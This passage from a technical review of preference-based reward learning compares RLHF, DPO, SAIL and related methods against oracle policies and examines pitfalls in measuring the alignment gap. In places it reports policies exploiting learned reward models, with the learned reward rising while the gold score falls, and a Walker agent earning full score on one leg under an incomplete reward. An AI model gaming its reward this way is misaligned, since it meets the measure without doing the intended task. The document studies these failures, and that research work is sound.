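where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The label part of the bound has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model the learner knows nothing about any others. The best it can do is pick the best relevant response among those it has seen, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

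To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of labels, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The trend persisted when the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

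On a curve of this shape, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels comes by about 10,000, and the final doubling adds only a tenth. A sweep that covers one doubling could easily look flat while the score is still rising. A clean test of the two explanations needs a label budget at which the old method has stopped improving, and this makes such a budget hard to find. If a gap remains at 300,000 labels, too few labels may still be the cause, but nobody could afford to collect enough to close it.

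Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets had more prompts as well as more labels, from two prompts in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, but selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written.

### Training on the gold reward and on a learned one

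Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, measured the alignment gap. Their framework trains the language model until differences in DPO's implicit reward between responses match differences in a target reward. Changing the target, the measure of mismatch or the source of the responses turns the method into DPO or one of several other known algorithms, so the researchers could vary one of these choices at a time.

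The gold model had 340 billion parameters, and the policies were 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. For each of 120,000 prompts, the starting model wrote several responses, and the dataset paired the response that the gold model scored highest with another chosen at random. Sun and colleagues then ran the same online algorithm twice, once on the gold reward and once on a reward model fitted to this dataset. They also trained policies offline with DPO, using the same preference pairs but not the gold scores themselves. The table gives the average gold score on test prompts, with the share of the oracle policy's improvement in parentheses.

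| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.284 | 5.469 |
| Online, gold reward (oracle policy) | 5.660 (100%) | 5.916 (100%) |
| Online, learned reward | 5.355 (19%) | 5.503 (8%) |
| Offline DPO | 5.503 (58%) | 5.805 (75%) |

Training on the learned reward produced almost no improvement. This is easy to miss from the normalized return, which is 0.95 for the smaller model, because the starting model already has 0.93. The learned reward kept rising while the gold score fell, so the policy was optimized successfully and the fault was in the reward model.

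DPO's result shows that the labels were not the main limit. They contained enough information for well over half of the oracle's improvement, but the method with a separate reward model didn't use it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, switching to DPO closed about 73% of the gap using the same labels. This is strong evidence that the choice of method can matter more than the number of labels, but it doesn't support PARL's explanation of why the method matters. DPO trained only on responses from the starting model, so its comparisons were as outdated as those used to train the learned reward, and it has no term for the policy's effect on the data.

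The dataset's design may explain part of the failure. Every comparison paired the best of several responses with a random one, so the reward model got little training in telling two good responses apart, which online training increasingly requires. Sun and colleagues didn't try to find the best way to train a reward model, and they didn't vary the number of labels.

The oracle policy itself was well short of the best attainable score. Sun and colleagues repeated online training on the gold reward, each time moving the reference for the penalty to the latest policy. The 70-billion model's score on a second set of prompts rose from 5.671 before training to 5.992 after one round and 6.157 after three, so the single-round oracle achieved about two thirds of the three-round improvement. Every gap in the table would probably be larger if measured against the three-round oracle.

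### Online and offline training on the same labels

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to label four public datasets, including one of summaries and one of helpful answers. The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these labels. The online method fitted a preference model of the same size to the labels and used it to judge pairs of responses from the current policy. Both methods used the same loss function. The online policy reached a higher peak on all four tasks, even though the researchers had tuned only the offline method extensively.

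The scores were win rates against an oracle policy trained online with the gold model, so a method that matched the oracle would score 50%. Tang and colleagues compare the two methods with each other but don't say whether either reached 50%.

They then tested possible reasons for the online advantage. One was that online training sees a wider variety of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, with the preference model's judgments, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. In the original order, these data reproduce the online run. Shuffled, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on most of the tasks, although the policy saw exactly the same responses. (With a simpler loss that just makes the preferred response more likely, the shuffled data did about as well as online training.)

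Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor-quality offline data explained the gap between online and offline training. They had the finished online policy write new pairs and the gold model label them. An offline policy trained on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, even though the responses were better and the labels came straight from the gold model. The responses were unlike anything the policy in training was likely to write. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

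These results support PARL's view that training data should match the current policy. But the best-performing method is of a kind that PARL criticizes, because it fits its preference model once, to a fixed dataset, without accounting for how the policy will change. The preference model judges fresh responses as the policy trains, but it is not refitted on new gold labels.

The same kind of method beat offline training in one study and lost to it badly in the other. The quality of the learned reward probably explains the difference. A third study suggests that the ranking can easily change. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) gave every method the same 278,496 labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model and measured how often that model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. With a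 1-billion-parameter policy, PPO on a learned reward won 62.9% of the time and DPO 43.7%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, PPO won 47.3% and DPO 64.8%, though each of these two figures comes from a single run.

The number of labels also affected how the methods ranked against each other. Ackermann and colleagues found that offline methods did better with fewer labels and online methods did better with more. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large, by contrast, a separate reward model had its largest advantage with the fewest comparisons. But they measured how well each reward ranked responses, and an accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a good policy. Tang and colleagues found little relation between ranking accuracy and policy quality among their offline runs.

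### Correcting the reward model for drift

Ackermann and colleagues' own method addresses stale comparisons without asking for new ones. They argue that if the reward model can't express the true reward, the best fit to the starting model's responses generally differs from the best fit to the current policy's, even with unlimited labels. This is the same problem as that of the robot whose reward model learned one value for all speeds. Their remedy is importance weighting. When refitting the reward model, they multiply each labeled pair's contribution to the loss by

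$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $\pi$ the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. On average, the old pairs then stand in for a sample from the current policy. The weights stay fixed while the reward model trains, so the method corrects for staleness but leaves out PARL's score-function term.

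In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward network with four hidden units, ordinary PPO stagnated, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum. In the language experiments, the method raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from PPO's 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. All the methods had the same labels, so the improvement comes from the strategy. However, the win rates are measured against reference summaries, so they don't show how close the policy came to one trained on the gold reward.

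The weights probably don't explain most of the improvement. Importance weights can vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Long responses can differ in probability by much larger factors, but even a weight of $e^{200}$ becomes only 1.22. The refitted reward model was therefore probably close to the original.

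The method also replaces the penalty for diverging from the starting model with one for diverging from the latest policy, updated after each round. In a test with one run per setting, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO in the main experiment.

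Moving the penalty doesn't change the reward model, and it lets the policy exploit that model further. Most of the improvement therefore came from shrinking the last term of the gap, the learner's failure to optimize its reward, which PARL's diagnosis doesn't cover. Weakening the original penalty also improved PPO, but by less.

### PARL's objective without the inner loop

The method closest to PARL comes from a group that includes five of its seven authors. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, start from the same two-level problem. For language models with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt:

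$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

DPO relies on the same formula. Substituting it into the upper level removes the reward model and leaves a single loss for the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta(y_w,y_l))\big], \qquad h_\theta(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

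Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the teacher decides which of the two responses is $y_w$. PARL needed a Hessian to compute how the policy changes with the reward. SAIL uses the same parameters for the policy and the reward, so the score-function term requires only $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$, which any policy gradient program can compute.

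This greatly reduces the computation needed to optimize the objective but doesn't change the objective itself. The earlier example with two trajectories is a case of SAIL's loss, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that picks each trajectory half the time, so SAIL would understate the difference in return too.

Ding and colleagues report that three variants of SAIL had higher win rates than DPO and instruction-tuned baselines, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This would be evidence about the alignment strategy only if all the methods had used the same number of labels, and it doesn't show how close SAIL came to a model trained on the true reward. Isolating the effect of the score-function term would require running SAIL with and without it on the same labels and scoring both versions with the gold model.

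In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) extend SAIL to labelers who make systematic mistakes. Their "oracle" is the labeler, not a policy trained on the true reward. They assume the labeler's probability of preferring either response may be wrong by up to $\rho$, and minimize the loss under the worst such error. The labeler's two possible answers to a query differ in loss by $\beta|h_\theta|$, so shifting a probability of $\rho$ to the answer with the higher loss adds $\rho\beta|h_\theta|$. The worst-case loss is therefore SAIL's loss plus $\rho\beta$ times the average of $|h_\theta|$.

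They tested this on an artificial problem with 12 possible responses per prompt and a labeler biased toward a certain style. In ten paired runs, the robust version had a lower worst-case loss than SAIL, 0.6932 against 0.6960. But its loss under the correct preferences was 0.6931, which is $\log 2$, the loss of a model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The average of $|h_\theta|$ had fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025. Either the policy had hardly moved from its starting point, or it wrote nearly the same response every time, so the two responses in a pair were usually identical. The loss is the same in both cases, and the main results don't report the true reward of the responses, so they don't show which happened. SAIL did little better, with a loss of 0.6923 under the correct preferences.

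## What a comparison with an oracle policy can and cannot show

The alignment gap depends on how well the oracle policy was trained, as well as on how much performance is lost by learning the reward from preferences. A weak oracle run makes the gap look smaller, as in the four-term breakdown. The gap can be near zero with a wrong reward model or large with a good one.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

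Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better with 1,400 labels than with the true reward, and other researchers found similar results. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) fitted rewards to comparisons from fixed datasets and trained policies on the same data. It tested five ways of choosing queries on 16 tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the oracle policy 100. On 10 of the 16 tasks, at least one method scored above 100.

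The highest score, 176, came from HalfCheetah with data from an expert policy. The oracle trained on that data had a true return of only 468, while the same algorithm with the true reward reached 4,096 on data from a mediocre policy. If the weaker oracle's runs set the scale, a score of 176 means a return of about 1,040, which is high only compared with that very weak oracle. Chance probably contributed too, since the best of five methods over three runs will sometimes score well by luck.

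A learned reward can also win because it is easier to optimize. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs among the responses that a language model is currently likely to write. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate parameter for each response $y$, the gradient for that parameter is

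$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every gradient is tiny, even when the reward ranks the responses perfectly.

Here is an invented example in which a policy writes response A half the time, B half the time and C almost never:

| Reward function | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Gradient for A |
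|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accurate model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Less accurate model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on the accurate model starts 50 times more slowly than training on the true reward, because most of the model's range goes to penalizing a response that the policy hardly ever writes. Training on the less accurate model starts twice as fast as on the true reward, so the resulting agent would be ahead of the oracle for a while, although both would eventually settle on A.

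Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with one that misranks nearly every pair is fast. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a separate parameter for each response.

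To test the theory, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on six substitutes for it. Five were reward models fitted to preference labels. The sixth was the true reward with the differences between outputs' rewards shrunk but their ranking unchanged. After normalization to a common scale, the variance was 0.256 for the true reward, between 0.314 and 0.630 for the fitted models, and 0.111 for the shrunk version.

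The squeezed version ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, a fitted model also worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the policies trained on fitted models leveled off sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell. The gap in this experiment was therefore negative at first and positive later.

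The fitted models' variance was highest when every comparison came from the policy's own initial responses and lowest when none did. This gives some support to PARL's concern about where comparisons come from. In further experiments with several language models, the best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a gap measured with one policy may not hold for another.

### Tasks where almost any reward works

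Before testing their methods, Shin and colleagues checked whether their tasks needed a reward. They replaced every reward in a dataset with either the dataset's average reward or zero, then trained policies on the modified data. The table gives some of these policies' true returns.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
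| Hopper, mediocre policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward, an agent trained with a constant reward did slightly better than one trained with the true reward. With zero rewards, the algorithm copies the recorded behavior, so it does well if that behavior was good. Copying doesn't help in the maze, where the recorded trips go to random places and the agent has to reach one particular goal.

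Suppose a policy trained on a learned reward had a return of 4,000 on the first HalfCheetah dataset. Its normalized return of 0.98 would overstate how well the reward was learned, because a policy trained with every reward set to zero already reaches 0.95. The learned reward would have closed only about half of the 198-point gap between the returns of the zero-reward and true-reward policies.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on random rewards and on the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets, agents with wrong rewards outperformed both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. They sometimes also outperformed an agent trained on the true reward.

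Their explanation depends on both the algorithms and the data. Algorithms that learn from fixed data are usually pessimistic, so they avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show. In the Hopper data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest episodes also have the highest returns. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore learns to stay upright, whatever its reward. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying. Such agents also did worse on datasets with more varied behavior, because they could stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good.

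Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and turn the result into a score for the dataset:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best return and the other terms are the returns with the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the score is 5. If the worst is 0, the score is 1, and the task really does test the reward.

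This problem mostly does not affect PEBBLE and A-PARL, because their agents learn from new experience and can try any behavior that earns a high reward. Li and colleagues contrast this online learning, which is sensitive to its reward, with offline learning, which is more robust. The problem is more likely to affect experiments on fixed datasets, such as those by Cho and colleagues on Meta-World. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often worked well on Meta-World tasks too, though they used different datasets.

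### Reward models that fail to train a second agent

In PEBBLE's loop, the policy and the reward model are trained together, and a comparison with the oracle tests only the policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model separately. After an ordinary run of preference-based learning, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They call the original agent the sampler and the new one the relearner.

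McKinney and colleagues trained every HalfCheetah reward model on 2,000 labels but varied how long the sampler trained between feedback sessions, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They trained ten reward models for each setting and five new agents, called relearners, on each reward model. When the sampler trained longer, it earned higher true returns, but the relearners earned lower ones. The setting with the smallest alignment gap therefore produced the worst reward models for training new agents.

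The likely reason is that a well-trained sampler gives the teacher mostly good behavior to compare. The reward model then learns to distinguish one good run from another, but its training data includes few comparisons that would help an untrained agent progress from poor behavior to good. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a simple grid world. If the hypothesis is right, concentrating comparisons on the current policy's behavior has a drawback that the usual comparison with an oracle doesn't detect.

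In another grid world, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The sampler rarely entered the other room, so the labels provided little information about it, and some reward networks assigned high rewards there by accident. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks solved the problem by reducing the accidental high rewards. The sampler's performance barely changed, so an ordinary comparison with an oracle would not have shown the improvement.

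Whether such failures matter depends on how the reward model will be used. As McKinney and colleagues acknowledge, someone who needs only a walking robot can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. But if the reward model will be reused with a better algorithm or a different robot, it must be able to train a new policy from scratch.

A reward model can also identify the best behavior while misranking the other options. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so a comparison with an oracle policy shows no gap. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward network trained in a small grid world closely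 matched the true reward there, but in a changed version of that world it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

### Telling a bad reward from bad training

A large gap can also mislead, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails even when the reward is good. A simple check, like the one suggested earlier for PEBBLE's stuck arm on Door Open, is to compare the preference-trained and oracle policies' returns under the learned reward. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, this check suggested that the fault lay with reinforcement learning on HalfCheetah with the most labels, and with the reward model on Reacher.

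The check needs no further training, but it covers only two policies. A reward model might correctly score the oracle policy above the trained one and still give a higher score to a third, much worse policy that a stronger learner would find. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and true rewards side by side during episodes of Walker and Sweep Into, and found them reasonably well aligned. But the episodes came from policies that PEBBLE had trained, so the plots don't show how the reward model would score unfamiliar behavior.

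Researchers have also developed measures that compare reward functions without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes potential shaping, which never changes the best policy, by converting each reward $R$ into

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for opposite rewards.

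If EPIC's distance between the true reward and the learned one is $D$, the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

in true return. $K$ measures how well the chosen transitions cover the behavior of the two optimal policies, and it is 1 at best. The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose that every true reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that discounted returns lie between −100 and 100. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1 and a possible loss of 160, out of a conceivable 200. To guarantee a loss below 2, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.999997.

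EPIC requires knowing the true reward and choosing transitions that cover what both policies would do. In Tien and colleagues' test with noisy labels, the EPIC distance depended heavily on the choice of transitions. A large distance doesn't prove harm, because when actions don't affect what happens, all policies do equally well under any given reward. EPIC also ignores shaping by design, so an agent can learn much faster from one reward than from another at zero distance from it.

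STARC, a later measure by Skalse and others, generalizes EPIC and also requires the true reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, tested it on a task where an agent picks up a key and opens a door. A reward that differs from the true one only by shaping should be at distance 0, but they measured 1.32, not far below the 1.60 for a constant reward. This contradicts the theory, so the error presumably came from how they estimated or implemented the measure.

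Their own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient of 2026, needs neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the candidate reward. It starts with a policy that imitates the rejected trajectories and moves it toward the preferred ones in steps,

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\hat A(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average action if an expert takes over afterward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In theory, each policy in the sequence is better than the one before. The coefficient is the rank correlation between this order and the order in which the candidate reward places the same policies.

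On HalfCheetah, the true reward and a shaped version of it both scored 0.99. A small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.75, and a large one lowered it to 0.52. A random reward scored −0.93. But Wang and colleagues built these rewards by hand and assumed their order of quality. They did not test rewards learned from preferences, or check whether the coefficient predicts the return of a policy trained on each reward.

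The method also assumes that all preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward. That is far from true in PEBBLE's early sessions, when both segments may show the agent falling and the preferred one is just less clumsy. If the estimate of the expert's values is poor, the policies may not improve in order, in which case the coefficient compares the reward with a faulty ranking. Even a high score applies only to the kind of behavior in the data.

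### Choices that change the number

The gap between a preference-trained agent and an oracle depends on when you measure it. Suppose the oracle scores 900 after 300,000 steps and 960 after a million, while the preference-trained agent scores 450 and 950. The gap shrinks from 450 to 10, so the agent learns more slowly but ends up almost as good. A method that speeds up its learning could narrow the gap a lot at 300,000 steps but barely change it at a million. B-Pref reports returns at convergence, whereas PARL's figure of up to 63% fewer samples measures learning speed.

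The normalized return also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If every step of a 1,000-step episode gave one extra point, an agent's return of 760 and an oracle's return of 960 would become 1,760 and 1,960, and the normalized return would rise from 0.79 to 0.90. When returns are negative, a worse agent can have a higher normalized return. Tien and colleagues' Reacher agent scored −13.3 with the fewest labels and the oracle scored −5.6, so the agent's normalized return is 2.4 even though it did much worse.

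Shin and colleagues removed this dependence on the scale by using a random policy as the zero point. But a small difference can still look large if the random policy is nearly as good as the oracle. On their traffic task, the random policy scored 117 and the oracle 160, so a score of 110 on the new scale, where the oracle scores 100, means that the policy trained on the learned reward beat the oracle by only about 4 points on the original scale.

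For robot-arm tasks, researchers usually report success rates, which don't measure how well the robot moves once it meets the success criterion. Success rate and average return can support different conclusions about whether more labels help. On Reacher, going from the fewest labels to the most raised the success rate slightly but made the average return much worse.

The comparison also depends on how runs are averaged. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean of ten runs, which leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters. If eight runs match the oracle and two score zero, the ordinary mean of the normalized returns is 0.8 but the interquartile mean is 1. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few unlucky runs, but here it hides a failure rate of one in five. McKinney and colleagues used only ten reward models for the 50 relearners in each setting. The extra relearners make the result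 for each reward model more precise, but they add little information about how much reward models vary.

The comparison also depends on how the oracle was trained. PEBBLE's learning curves include its exploration phase, but Lee and colleagues describe no such phase for the oracle, which ran soft actor-critic with its original settings. That comparison shows how the whole method performs against ordinary reinforcement learning, but some of PEBBLE's success may come from better exploration rather than from its reward model. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave the oracles the exploration phase too and tuned every algorithm separately for each task, so the gap there better measures what the agent loses by learning its reward from labels.

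### A perfect score on one leg

All of these comparisons use the benchmark's reward as the standard, but on Walker that standard is incomplete because it doesn't require the robot to use both legs. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on this reward learned to walk on one leg and still earned the maximum score.

They then trained the robot with PEBBLE on 200 comparisons, which they made themselves in at most an hour, and it learned to walk on two legs. They show both gaits in video frames but don't report the new gait's score on the benchmark's reward. If the new gait scored 900 and the one-legged gait 1,000, the alignment gap would be 100 points, even though the lower-scoring gait is the one the researchers wanted.
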